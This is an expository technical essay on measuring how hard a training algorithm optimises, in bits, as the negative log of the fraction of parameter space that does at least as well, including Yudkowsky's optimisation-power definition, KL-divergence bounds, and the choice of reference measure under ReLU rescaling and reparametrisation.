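# Measuring how hard a learning algorithm optimises by the fraction of parameter space that does as well

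## Scoring a trained network by how few parameter settings match it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes those numbers until the function does some task well. One way to score the result is to ask what fraction of all possible parameter settings would do the task at least as well. A fraction of one in ten means that picking settings at random would soon match the trained network, while one in a trillion means that training has found a rare setting. A logarithm turns the fraction into a number of bits, which can serve as a measure of how hard the training procedure has optimised.

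The parameter space of a network with d parameters is the set of all their possible settings, with one dimension for each parameter. The number d is two in the example below and in the billions for large language models. A loss function L assigns each setting θ a number, L(θ), that measures how badly the network does on the training data, so lower is better. The loss might be the share of training examples the network gets wrong, or the average squared distance between its outputs and the right ones. Training usually starts at a random setting and moves to a final one by gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest.

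### The definition

Two choices fix the score. The loss threshold, ε, is the loss that a setting must reach or beat to count as a solution. To score a particular training run, set ε to the loss that the run reached. The reference distribution, μ0, is the probability distribution over parameter settings against which fractions are counted. It is usually the distribution from which training draws its starting point, and a different choice gives a different score. With these in hand:

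- The solution set S(ε) contains every setting θ with L(θ) ≤ ε.
- The solution fraction is F(ε) = μ0(S(ε)), the probability that one draw from the reference distribution lands in the solution set.
- The optimisation bits are B(ε) = −log2 F(ε).

When each parameter can take only finitely many values, the fraction can be found by counting settings. With Q possible values for each of d parameters, there are Q^d settings, and if at least one of them is a solution, B is at most d × log2 Q. For a network of 1,000 weights with 16 possible values each, B is therefore at most 4,000 bits. Counting doesn't work for real-valued parameters, because no uniform distribution exists over an unbounded space. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) uses the common substitutes, taking the weights within each layer to be either Gaussian or uniform over a bounded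 range.

The threshold matters for a similar reason. Suppose a model has one real parameter, the right value is exactly 2, and the loss is the squared error. Only θ = 2 has zero loss, and a continuous distribution assigns zero probability to any single point, so F(0) = 0 and B(0) is infinite. Any threshold above zero includes an interval around 2 and makes the score finite. Losses that count mistakes are less prone to this problem, since a classifier's parameters can usually change a little without changing any of its answers.

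Several literatures study this set under different names. *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* (2021) calls it the loss sub-level set and studies the probability of reaching it when training is restricted to a random slice of parameter space. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, call the case ε = 0 the interpolating parameter set. They treat it as a geometric object with a dimension, then thicken it by a small distance to include networks that nearly fit the data. Older work on classifiers uses the term "version space" for the settings that agree with every training example.

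### Bits, and the cost of guessing

The solution fraction F determines how many random guesses it takes, on average, to find a solution. If a learner draws settings independently from μ0 until it hits a solution, its first success comes on draw t with probability (1 − F)^(t−1) × F, so it needs 1/F draws on average, which is 2^B. Buzaglo and colleagues analyse this procedure under the name Guess and Check, mostly for the case where the learner stops at a perfect fit, and they extend it to stopping at a threshold.

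The number of draws needed to succeed varies considerably around its average. The chance of at least one success in τ draws is 1 − (1 − F)^τ, so when F is small, a 95% chance of success takes about 3/F draws. At 20 bits, the average is about a million draws, and a 95% chance takes a little over three million. Conversely, a searcher who makes n blind guesses and keeps the best one can expect to score roughly log2 n bits, so each further bit takes twice as many guesses.

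*Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (2020) uses the scores of untrained networks with random weights as evidence of how hard a task is. On an easy task, a fair share of these networks do well.

The logarithm is there partly for convenience of scale. A function that assigns one of two labels at random fits n training labels with probability 1/2^n, a baseline that appears in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024). For 1,000 labels this is about one in 10^301, and it is easier to write 1,000 bits. (Random networks are not random functions. Many of them lean towards giving every input the same label, so their chance of fitting a given data set can lie well away from the baseline.)

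Logarithms also make the score additive. If one requirement leaves a quarter of parameter space and a second leaves half of that quarter, an eighth remains, and the score is 2 + 1 = 3 bits. This makes it possible to count how many bits a further example or a further drop in loss adds.

Buzaglo and colleagues also use an identity that relates B to the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Restricting μ0 to the solution set and rescaling it to total 1 multiplies its density by 1/F everywhere in the set. The log of the ratio between the new and old densities is therefore the same at every solution, and the divergence of the restricted distribution, which describes a random setting that works, from the original, which describes any random setting, is exactly B bits.

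### Where the idea comes from

The method predates its use on neural networks and originally had a broader purpose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, set it out in 2008 in a series of blog posts about what intelligence is. *Optimization* (2008) gives an early version, in which a process that exerts 20 bits of optimisation can hit a one-in-a-million target. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) gives a fuller version, which requires a preference ordering and a measure over the space of outcomes. The ordering belongs to the agent or process under study and ranks outcomes from worse to better. The measure can be a simple count if the space is finite. Yudkowsky adds up the measure of all outcomes ranked at least as high as the one achieved, then divides by the measure of the whole space. The result is the probability that a random selection would have done at least as well.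 Yudkowsky then takes the base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal, on the ground that most optimisation processes hit targets exponentially smaller than one in a trillion.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates the definition more formally. For example, getting the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least as good. The paper also replaces counting with a default distribution, which is one's beliefs about what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action. This gives a bit a definite meaning in terms of probability even when there are infinitely many outcomes. It also partly answers an early objection in *How to measure optimisation power* to the claim that a one-in-a-million solution carries 19.9 bits: "what exactly is meant by a million random tries?" The tries are independent draws from the default distribution,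 although someone still has to justify that distribution.

In the special case of training, the outcomes are the parameter settings, ranked with lower loss as better, and the measure is μ0. The outcome achieved is the setting at which training stopped. A setting ranks equal or higher if its loss is at or below ε, so Yudkowsky's fraction becomes F(ε).

In the general setting, the observer often does not know what a process prefers, and Yudkowsky discusses how to infer preferences from behaviour without reading a purpose into a random string of coin flips. With a neural network, the loss function the programmer wrote already gives the ordering, so the observer only has to choose the measure over parameter space.

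### A classifier on a circle

A simple geometric example is a classifier with two weights, w1 and w2, that receives a point in the plane with coordinates x1 and x2. It labels the point positive if w1x1 + w2x2 is above zero and negative otherwise. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes no label, so the labels depend only on the direction of (w1, w2), and the parameter space reduces to a circle. The reference distribution is uniform over that circle. (Drawing both weights independently from the same Gaussian centred on zero gives the same distribution of directions.) The classifier labels a point positive exactly when the direction of (w1, w2) is less than 90° from the direction of the point.

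Suppose every training point should come out positive, and let the loss be the share of points that come out negative. Training has reached zero loss, so ε = 0. Points at 0° and 90° then require a direction between −90° and 90° and also between 0° and 180°. The directions that meet both demands run from 0° to 90°, a quarter of the circle. Here is what happens as points arrive one at a time:

| Training points | Directions with zero loss | F(0) | B(0) |
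|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −90° to 90° | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 0°, 90° | 0° to 90° | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| 0°, 90°, 135° | 45° to 90° | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| 0°, 90°, 135°, 30° | 45° to 90° | 1/8 | 3 bits |

The point at 135° admits directions from 45° to 225°, which halves the remaining quarter to the arc from 45° to 90°. The point at 30° admits directions from −60° to 120°, which includes that whole arc, so it rules out nothing more. Any classifier that fits the first three points therefore also labels the fourth correctly, without being trained on it. Random guessing would take eight draws on average to fit either the first three points or all four.

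The number of bits a point adds depends on when it arrives, though the final total is the same in any order. If the point at 30° had come second, after the one at 0°, the allowed arc would have been 150° wide and the score 1.26 bits, a gain of about a quarter of a bit.

The threshold can also vary. If training on the earlier three points at 0°, 90° and 135° stopped with one still wrong, ε would be 1/3. Every direction from 0° to 180°, half the circle, gets at least two points right, so the run would score 1 bit, compared with 3 bits for a perfect fit. If the run got only one point right, seven eighths of the circle would do at least as well, and it would score 0.19 bits.

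In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) study the same classifier with any number of weights, where the circle becomes a sphere in many dimensions. They define the information gained from an example as the negative logarithm of the fraction of the version-space volume that remains after it. An example that cuts the volume in half yields 1 bit, the most that a well-chosen example can yield on average. Random examples yield less as learning goes on, because they are less likely to cut the remaining region. On the circle, if the labels come from a direction inside the 45° arc, a new point at a random angle has a one in four chance of cutting the arc and otherwise adds no information.

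### Two questions about the score

B depends on the algorithm only through the loss it reached. On the three-point problem, gradient descent and a lucky run of blind guesses both reach zero loss, so both score 3 bits. Yudkowsky had already distinguished his measure from effort in 2008, when a reader objected that climbing a single hill seems less impressive than finding the highest of many peaks.

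All network directions between 45° and 90° fit the training data equally well, but they disagree on some other points. For example, those below 70° label a new point at 340° positive, while the rest label it negative. A large number of bits doesn't guarantee good predictions either. *Information, prediction, and query by committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) gives an example in which a learner must locate a point in a unit square and may ask whether one coordinate lies above or below a chosen value. A learner who asks only about the first coordinate can halve the remaining area with every question, gaining a full bit each time, but its prediction error levels off above zero because it never learns anything about the second coordinate.

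The second question is whether anyone can define and measure the score for real networks. A protractor is enough for the circle, but in a space of millions of dimensions the choice of reference distribution matters, and guessing until something works is infeasible at hundreds of bits. Researchers have tried to estimate such quantities indirectly. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) uses a specialised sampling method to estimate how much of the weight space of binary networks reaches each level of accuracy. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) starts from one trained network and estimates the probability of landing in the region around it where the network stays about as good. If every setting in that region meets the threshold, the region's probability is at most F(ε), so the number of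 bits computed from it is at least B(ε).

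## What the score says about the learning algorithm

The score B(ε) describes the result of a single run of a learning algorithm. Gradient descent starts at a random setting and usually takes the training examples in random order, so two runs on the same data end at different networks, often with different losses. A claim about the algorithm therefore has to cover all of its runs, and different ways of doing this can give different answers.

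### One result, many runs

Let π be the distribution of trained networks, which gives the probability that a run ends at each setting. Three quantities then describe training:

- The score of one result is B at the loss which that run reached.
- The expected score is the average of these scores over runs. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses the same average to extend Yudkowsky's definition from an outcome to an action.
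- The KL divergence of the procedure, KL(π‖μ0), is the average over runs of log2(π(θ)/μ0(θ)). It measures how far training has moved the whole distribution away from the reference distribution.

Unlike the two scores, the KL divergence does not depend on loss. If μ0 is uniform over the settings of the earlier network (1,000 weights with 16 possible values each), a program that always outputs the same setting has a KL divergence of 4,000 bits, even if that setting has the highest loss and so scores 0 bits.

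The quantities are linked when the algorithm is reliable. Suppose every run ends in S(ε), and let μS be the restricted reference distribution, whose density at every solution is 1/F(ε) times that of μ0. Then every solution satisfies

log2(π/μ0) = log2(π/μS) + log2(1/F(ε)).

Averaging over runs gives

KL(π‖μ0) = KL(π‖μS) + B(ε).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. An algorithm that always lands in S(ε) therefore has a KL divergence from μ0 of at least B(ε). The two are equal only if the algorithm's results have the same distribution as random draws from μ0 that land in S(ε). Guess and Check meets this condition by construction. Whether gradient descent comes close is an empirical question, which a later section covers.

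The term KL(π‖μS) measures how much the algorithm narrows its results beyond what the loss requires. In the circle example with three training points, the solutions are the arc from 45° to 90°. If an algorithm's results spread evenly over this arc, their KL divergence from the uniform distribution over the whole circle is B(0), or 3 bits. If they spread evenly over only the lower half of the arc, the divergence is 4 bits, and if the algorithm always ends at exactly 60°, it is infinite. Every run of all three algorithms still scores 3 bits.

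Real algorithms sometimes fail to reach S(ε). If a run reaches it with probability 1 − δ, a similar argument gives KL(π‖μ0) ≥ (1 − δ)B(ε) − h(δ), where h(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ, which is at most 1 bit. For example, if B(ε) is 1,000 bits and the algorithm reaches S(ε) with probability 0.9, the KL divergence must be at least 899.5 bits.

The expected score can also mislead because it hides the spread between runs. An algorithm that scores 1,000 bits in one run out of a hundred and 1 bit in the rest has an expected score of 11 bits. The best of a thousand blind guesses has about the same expected score, so it is safer to report the score of each run.

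### What blind search scores

An untrained network still has a positive score on average. If its parameters are drawn from μ0 and ties have probability zero, the fraction of settings that do at least as well is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The score is minus the base-2 logarithm of this fraction, so it averages 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits.

The best of N draws has the largest of N such scores. Each score follows an exponential distribution, as the lifetime of a light bulb that fails at random is usually modelled. If N bulbs last one year each on average, the first failure comes after an average of 1/N years, the second after a further 1/(N − 1), and so on, until the last bulb fails after a further year. The last bulb therefore lasts H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N years on average, where H_N is the harmonic number. A single score averages 1/ln 2 bits instead of one year, so the best of N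 draws scores H_N/ln 2 bits on average.

The KL divergence of the same procedure is log2 N − (1 − 1/N)/ln 2, which is smaller:

| Draws | Expected score of the best (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.23 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 7.48 | 5.22 |
| 1,000 | 10.80 | 8.52 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.76 | 18.49 |

The gap settles at about 2.3 bits as N grows. This is consistent with the lower bound, which applies to an algorithm that always lands in a fixed solution set, because the best of N draws is occasionally poor. These corrections hardly matter for a run that scores hundreds of bits, but they do for a small problem, where ties change them further. With three points on the circle, a blind draw gets all three right with probability 1/8, two with probability 3/8 and one with probability 3/8, so its expected score is only 0.82 bits.

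The score has the same form as a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this extreme by chance alone. A reader commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* argued that it is a fallacy to treat such a figure as evidence of an optimiser. If we know that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. To infer the process from the score, we also need to know what scores the candidate processes tend to produce.

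### Power and effort

The definition does not include the number of trials or the computing time. In the discussion under Stuart Armstrong's 2012 post *How to measure optimisation power*, one commenter objected that exhaustive search would therefore get the highest possible score. Another compared finding y such that x + y = z, which takes one subtraction, with finding truth values that satisfy a long logical formula, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in general. If y has 100 binary digits, and the formula has 100 variables and a single solution, a random guess succeeds with probability 1/2^100 in both cases. Both answers score 100 bits, so the score is very weak evidence of how sophisticated the solver is.

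Yudkowsky separated his measure from effort in 2008 because effort depends on who is searching. A problem that is easy for one mind may be too hard for another. Since a program can now play provably correct checkers, he argued, a standard based on effort would imply that playing checkers takes no optimisation at all. He thought impressiveness needed a more complicated measure. The reply in the 2012 discussion was that resources enter indirectly, since a system that runs out of time before achieving anything gets no credit. That works for a particular system, with its code, hardware and time limit, but not for an algorithm in the abstract, because exhaustive search gets a different score after ten minutes than after ten years.

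For training, the practical answer is to report the compute next to the bits. Blind search then provides an exchange rate. A million evaluations of the loss buy about 21 bits by luck alone, so if a training run makes a million evaluations and scores 1,000 bits, some 979 bits must come from the way the algorithm chooses where to look next. (The comparison is a little generous to gradient descent, whose steps cost more than a blind guess. Each gradient supplies a number for every parameter, where a guess supplies only its loss.)

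A more basic limit is that, on one task with one reference distribution, B depends only on the loss, so ranking two networks by B can't reverse their order by loss. But B measures the difference between them in bits, which shows whether going from a loss of 0.3 to 0.2 took two more bits of optimisation or two thousand.

### The endpoint and the default

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that the measure depends only on a process's outcome, using the example of a person with two buttons. One button brings about the best possible world by that person's standards, and the other produces a taco. Each takes one press, but their scores are vastly different, and whatever made the first button so effective happened before anyone pressed it.

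Fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network a little further, has the same structure. If we score the result against random initial weights, an hour of fine-tuning gets credit for the months of training before it. Because bits add, we can correct for this by subtracting the network's starting score from its final score, as long as both use the same loss function. A network that starts at 900 bits and ends at 950 has gained 50 from the fine-tuning. This still leaves out the optimisation done by the people who chose the architecture and the learning rate. Yudkowsky made a related point about IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, which its programmers had to optimise only once, although the machine had to solve each game afresh.

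The default distribution raises a harder problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and the same commenter suspected that saying what would happen by default is nearly the whole problem of saying what makes a task hard. A comment on *Optimisation Measures* (2023) quotes a similar worry from Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents. Suppose a friend drives a passenger to the airport through unfamiliar streets. To score the driver, we might compare the arrival with the result of taking random turns at each junction. But the passenger knows that the driver is competent, and so doesn't expect random turns to lead to the airport only by luck. Building the baseline means forgetting the driver's competence while keeping every other belief about the city, and Demski doubts that there is a general recipe for doing this.

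Training a network is an unusually favourable case, because a computer actually draws a setting from μ0 before training starts, and anyone can see what happens without training by not running it. The baseline also doesn't depend on what the observer knows. But it does reflect some design, since engineers choose the initial distribution so that training will go well. If a better initial distribution makes solutions more common, B falls even though the final network is just as good, because the initial distribution has contributed more and training less.

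### How much better is one loss than another?

In *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong objected that a solution might take ten thousand more bits to find and be only slightly better. One reply was that this is a fact about the problem, which a measure ought to reveal. If half of all solutions achieve 99% of the possible value, another hundred bits can't add much value.

The reply is fair for a single result, but the difficulty returns when we average over runs. *Optimisation Measures* gives an example that applies directly to losses. Suppose three settings are equally likely under μ0, with losses of 4, 1 and 0. One algorithm always reaches a loss of 1, which two of the three settings match or beat, so it scores 0.58 bits. A second algorithm ends at 0 half the time and at 4 half the time. Its average loss is 2, twice that of the first, yet its expected score is higher, at 0.79 bits.

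Several proposals try to account for how much better one outcome is than another. They use a utility function, such as the negative of the loss, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. Only ratios of differences in utility are meaningful, so a good measure shouldn't change if we multiply all utilities by a positive number or add a constant to them.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* first asks what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. That share changes when we add a constant to the utility function. The next attempt measures utility from the worst outcome upwards, which gives the best setting in the example a score of log2(7/4), or 0.81 bits. Adding a fourth setting with a loss of 1,000 that μ0 never produces raises the score to 1.58 bits, although nothing that can happen has changed. Both posts claim that a terrible but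 impossible outcome can push the score as low as one likes. Under the formula in *Optimisation Measures*, the score instead rises towards Yudkowsky's original, and the weighting by utility has less and less effect. Either way, the measure depends on something irrelevant, and a loss with no upper limit has no worst outcome to measure from.

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), by John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, instead defines optimising a system as reducing the average number of bits needed to describe its state in a fixed code that gives better states shorter descriptions. For a finite set of states, any utility function corresponds to such a code, and minimising the average description length is the same as maximising expected utility. This average is the sum of the outcome's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and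 the KL divergence of the outcome's distribution from the one for which the code is ideal.

This is an attractive way to interpret a utility function, but *Towards Measures of Optimisation* identifies a flaw in using it to measure optimisation. The number of bits one action saves over another equals the difference in their expected utilities, so doubling all utilities doubles the bits. In training, a drop in loss from 2 to 1 could count as 1 bit or 10 depending on an arbitrary scale, regardless of how rare the result is.

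*Optimisation Measures* then asks whether any measure could do better. It compares a default distribution over outcomes with the one that an action brings about, and sets six formal conditions:

- The measure changes continuously with both distributions and with the utilities.
- Multiplying utilities by a positive number changes nothing.
- Adding a constant to them changes nothing.
- If expected utility stays the same, the measure is zero.
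- If one action gives higher expected utility than another, it scores higher.
- The score of a gamble between two actions is the matching average of their scores.

A seventh, deliberately informal condition is that the measure should be interesting and not weird. A measure meets the first six conditions exactly when it is the expectation of a rescaled utility function whose zero lies at the default. The proof first uses the condition on gambles to show that the measure is an average of scores for single outcomes. These averages must rank all gambles as expected utility does, so by a standard theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the scores are the original utilities up to scale and a constant. The fourth condition fixes the constant.

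In training, one such measure is the drop in average loss as a share of the gap between two fixed reference losses. This is sensible to report, but it contains no information about rarity. The paper calls its result only moderately strong evidence that the six conditions leave no interesting measure, because it doesn't rule out a cleverer choice of scale.

Yudkowsky's score meets three of the six conditions, the two on rescaling and the one on gambles. One of its three failures is that it gives a blind draw 1.44 bits, when a procedure that changes nothing ought to score zero. It isn't obvious that all three failures are faults. A commenter asked why someone who wants money should get more credit for taking a menial job than for a successful armed robbery that pays less. The robbery is harder, and a measure of difficulty ought to reflect that. The authors agreed, but replied that one might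 want to credit only useful optimisation. The six conditions mostly describe usefulness, whereas B describes difficulty relative to chance.

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, suggested dropping the condition on gambles. His measure is the smallest change to the default distribution, measured by KL divergence, that would achieve at least the algorithm's expected utility. The result depends on the direction of the divergence. *Optimisation Measures* takes it from the default to the new distribution. Suppose utility is 1 for landing in a one-in-a-trillion solution set and 0 otherwise, and an algorithm succeeds 99 times in 100. The measure then gives about 6.6 bits, and would give the same for a one-in-a-billion set, because it depends mostly on how rarely the algorithm fails. In the other direction, the divergence is 39.4 bits, and for an algorithm that never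 fails it is exactly B(ε).

### How many bits can the data supply?

A program could carry the weights of a good network in its source code and output them without reading any data. It would score as high as a program that learned the same weights from data. To tell the two apart, we have to vary the data and see whether the weights change too. This raises the question of how many bits of optimisation a given amount of information can account for.

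In *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock*, Wentworth conjectured a general version of this, that seeing one more bit of the environment allows at most one more bit of optimisation, measured by how much the outcome reveals about a randomly assigned goal. The conjecture is false, though it holds in a simple case where the outcome records whether an action bit differs from a hidden random bit. Someone who can't see the hidden bit has no influence over the outcome, and someone who can see it controls one bit. For a counterexample, suppose a 50-bit password protects a channel that carries a million bits. A sender without the password conveys about a billionth of a bit on average, but learning those 50 bits lets them convey about a million.

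*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (2023) adds that, besides the password, the sender knows that there is a lock and what it controls. The post's model is a string of bits that evolves by reversible rules. Writing those rules out in full always takes more bits than the optimisation they allow. But regular rules compress well, and the author doubts that a strict limit exists.

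One-for-one limits do hold for other quantities. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved one for entropy in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* and developed it in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). A controller that observes a system can reduce the system's entropy by at most the largest reduction possible without observing it, plus the mutual information between the observed state and the control. (Mutual information is the average number of bits learned about one variable by observing another.) This is only an upper bound because, as *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* points out, a controller can have plenty of information and waste it.

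*Do-Divergence* proves a version for KL divergence. The divergence between the outcomes of an observer's actions and the outcomes of the same mix of actions taken blindly is at most the mutual information between actions and observations. For example, to sort n gas molecules into one half of a box, Maxwell's demon needs at least n bits about where they are.

Training fits this pattern, with the data as the observation and the final weights as the action. Let π now depend on the data set, and let π̄ be its average over all the data sets that might have come up. Splitting the logarithm as before gives

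average KL(π‖μ0) = I + KL(π̄‖μ0),

where I is the mutual information between the data and the trained weights. If the algorithm always reaches the threshold, the left side is at least the average of B(ε). The bits of optimisation therefore have two possible sources: information from the data, and a tendency of the algorithm to favour certain settings whatever the data. For the program with built-in weights, I is zero and everything sits in the second term.

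Suppose a task has two training points with yes-or-no labels, and all four labellings are equally likely. If the fractions of parameter space that fit them are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, a perfect fit scores 1, 2, 3 or 3 bits, an average of 2.25. The labels contain only 2 bits. If the algorithm samples μ0 restricted to the solutions, the extra 0.25 bits is KL(π̄‖μ0), which is positive because the trained networks divide evenly among the four labellings and the untrained ones do not.

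The second term can be far larger. Suppose a single random label decides between a region that fills almost the whole space and one that fills only 1/2^50 of the space. The average score is then 25 bits. One bit comes from the data, and the other 24 come from the algorithm's ability to find the tiny region when the label selects it, much as the sender knew about the lock.

The first term is easy to bound for a realistic data set. With 50,000 fixed images in ten classes, the labels can supply at most 50,000 × log2 10 bits, or about 166,000. If an algorithm always reaches the threshold and its score, averaged over possible labellings, exceeds this limit, the excess can't have come from the labels.

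## Choosing a measure over a continuous parameter space

There is no obvious reference distribution for real-valued weights, and the choice can change the score enormously. Suppose a network has a single weight and solves its task whenever that weight lies between 1 and 2. Five possible reference distributions give five different scores:

| Reference distribution for the weight | Probability of landing between 1 and 2 | Score |
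|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 0.136 | 2.9 bits |
| Uniform from −10 to 10 | 0.05 | 4.3 bits |
| Uniform from −100 to 100 | 0.005 | 7.6 bits |
| Every finite 32-bit floating-point number equally likely | 0.002 | 9.0 bits |
| Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 | 8 × 10^−24 | 76.8 bits |

These differences add up over independent weights. If a network had a million weights and each had to lie between 1 and 2, its score would range from 2.9 million to 76.8 million bits, depending on the measure.

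### Infinite volumes

No probability distribution on an unbounded line treats all parameter settings alike. If the line is divided into intervals of length 1, each interval must have the same probability, and infinitely many equal probabilities add up to either zero or infinity, not 1. Lebesgue measure, which is ordinary length, area, volume and their equivalents in higher dimensions, does treat all settings alike, but it gives the whole space an infinite volume.

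The solution set often has infinite volume too. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* gives an example from a 4,810-parameter network that classifies handwritten digits. Several pixels are never used in the validation images, so the weights attached to them do not affect the network's behaviour on those images. These weights can take any value, so the set of equally good networks extends infinitely in those directions.

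Measuring the fraction inside a large region and letting the region grow does not help either. Suppose there are two weights, u and v, and the solutions are the settings where |v| > |u|. Solutions fill half of any square centred on the origin, but three quarters of any rectangle centred there that is twice as long in the v direction. These fractions stay the same as the shapes grow to cover the whole plane, so the limit depends on the shape chosen.

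*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) proved that infinite volume is the normal case for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies the output by α. In a network with one hidden layer and no biases, we can therefore multiply all the first layer's weights by α and divide all the second layer's weights by α without changing the function the network computes.

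This rescaling can change volumes enormously. Let the layers have n1 and n2 weights, and take a small box around some setting. Rescaling stretches n1 of its sides by α and shrinks the other n2 by the same factor, so its volume is multiplied by

α^n1 × α^(−n2) = α^(n1 − n2).

With 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, n1 is 78,400 and n2 is 1,000. Doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's multiplies the volume by 2^77,400, a difference of 77,400 bits, without changing any output.

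Rescaling implies that the solution set S(ε) has infinite volume. It changes no losses, so it maps S(ε) onto itself, and the volume of S(ε) must equal α^(n1 − n2) times itself. If n1 and n2 differ, the volume must be zero or infinite. It can't be zero if the loss is continuous and some setting beats the threshold, because a small ball around that setting then also lies in S(ε). If n1 and n2 are equal, rescaling preserves volume, and Dinh and colleagues choose α large enough that the rescaled ball does not overlap the original. Repeating the step gives infinitely many separate regions of equal volume in S(ε).

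Since α can vary continuously, all these balls belong to one connected region. The theorem therefore applies to the region around each minimum separately, as long as neither layer is entirely zero. Every minimum has infinite volume, so volume can't be used to distinguish networks that generalise from those that don't. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), a later paper with a similar title, argues that a local measure may be more useful, since test loss varies across these regions. But a local volume is finite only because some rule limits the region being measured, and two rescaled sets of parameters that compute the same function can then have different local volumes.

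Each hidden unit can also be rescaled separately without changing the function the network computes. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) reports that several measures of flatness that are unaffected by rescaling whole layers still change when single units are rescaled. Swapping hidden units also leaves the function unchanged. With 100 units there are 100! equivalent orderings, so counting only one of them instead of all of them changes the result by 525 bits. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that transformers may have even richer symmetries.

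### Boxes and coordinates

The simplest repair is to allow each weight only values between −R and R. The parameter space is then a box with finite volume, and fractions make sense. They also depend on R. If the solution set fits inside the box, widening every side by 1% leaves the solution set as it was and multiplies the volume of the box by 1.01^d. For a million parameters this adds 14,355 bits to the score, and doubling every side adds a million. (Directions in which the solution set reaches the walls grow along with the box, and contribute nothing to the change.)

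The box also depends on which numbers we choose as parameters. Suppose a network has a scale parameter s between 0.01 and 100, and its solutions are the settings with s at most 1. A uniform distribution over s gives the solutions a probability of about 1% and a score of 6.7 bits. Many programs store the logarithm of s instead, and a uniform distribution over the logarithm gives a probability of 1/2 and a score of 1 bit.

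Dinh and colleagues used this freedom to argue against flatness, the idea that a network generalises well if its loss stays low over a wide region around its parameters. By choosing suitable coordinates, they could make a minimum much flatter or sharper without changing the network's predictions. One of their examples is weight normalisation, a common technique that writes a weight vector as a length times a direction. A second vector, v, supplies the direction. The length of v has no effect, so every minimum again has infinite volume in these coordinates.

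*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) distinguishes reparametrisation from the rescaling of layers. Rescaling moves from one setting to another in the same space, whereas reparametrisation describes the same setting with different numbers. Lengths and volumes in parameter space depend on a metric, a matrix G(θ) that specifies how far apart nearby settings are. The volume of a small region is √det G times its ordinary volume. People usually take G to be the identity matrix and leave it out. If they then change coordinates and leave it out again, they change the geometry without noticing. The paper's remedy is to transform G along with the coordinates, which keeps volumes the same.

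In one example, the paper estimates the log marginal likelihood of a trained network, which is the log of the probability of the data averaged over possible weights. The estimate was −212.7 in the usual coordinates and −227.1 after the same network was rewritten with weight normalisation, though the part that comes from the loss was −143.4 both times. The estimates differ because weight normalisation adds parameters and the usual calculation ignores the metric. The metric can also affect comparisons between optimisers. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, found much sharper minima than standard stochastic gradient descent once sharpness was measured with the metric that each method implies.

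The measure used for the solution fraction must also be transformed when the coordinates change. A uniform distribution over s becomes a non-uniform one over log s, under which the solutions keep their 1% probability. Dinh and colleagues themselves note that flatness depends on coordinates but KL divergence doesn't, and B(ε) is a KL divergence. So changing coordinates doesn't affect B(ε) once μ0 is fixed, but this doesn't help us choose μ0. Kristiadi and colleagues show that any metric gives consistent answers when transformed properly, so consistency is no reason to prefer one metric over another. *On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) argues that curvature should depend on the parametrisation, and that the mistake in the debate was to compare two parameter spaces as if they were one.

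Symmetries such as rescaling need a different treatment, in which all equivalent parameter settings are merged into a single point to form a quotient space. The loss is constant along each family of equivalent settings, so every network is flat in those directions regardless of its data. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) argues that flatness is not very informative until these directions are removed.

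*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) sums the curvature of the loss over the directions that remain after factoring out symmetries. If stochastic gradient descent is stable near a perfect fit (small deviations do not grow on average), this sum is at most twice the batch size divided by the learning rate. In a test on a ReLU network with ten hidden units and 25 training examples, all 11 stable combinations of batch size and learning rate satisfied the bound. But the definition still requires choosing a metric on the quotient space.

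### The initialisation distribution

Scherlis and Belrose replace ordinary volume with the distribution from which training draws its initial weights. The total probability is 1, so every solution set has a finite measure. An unused parameter doesn't change a solution set's measure, because it can take any value, and the probabilities of all its values add up to 1. In the ReLU example, copies with extreme values of α still belong to the solution set but have almost no probability.

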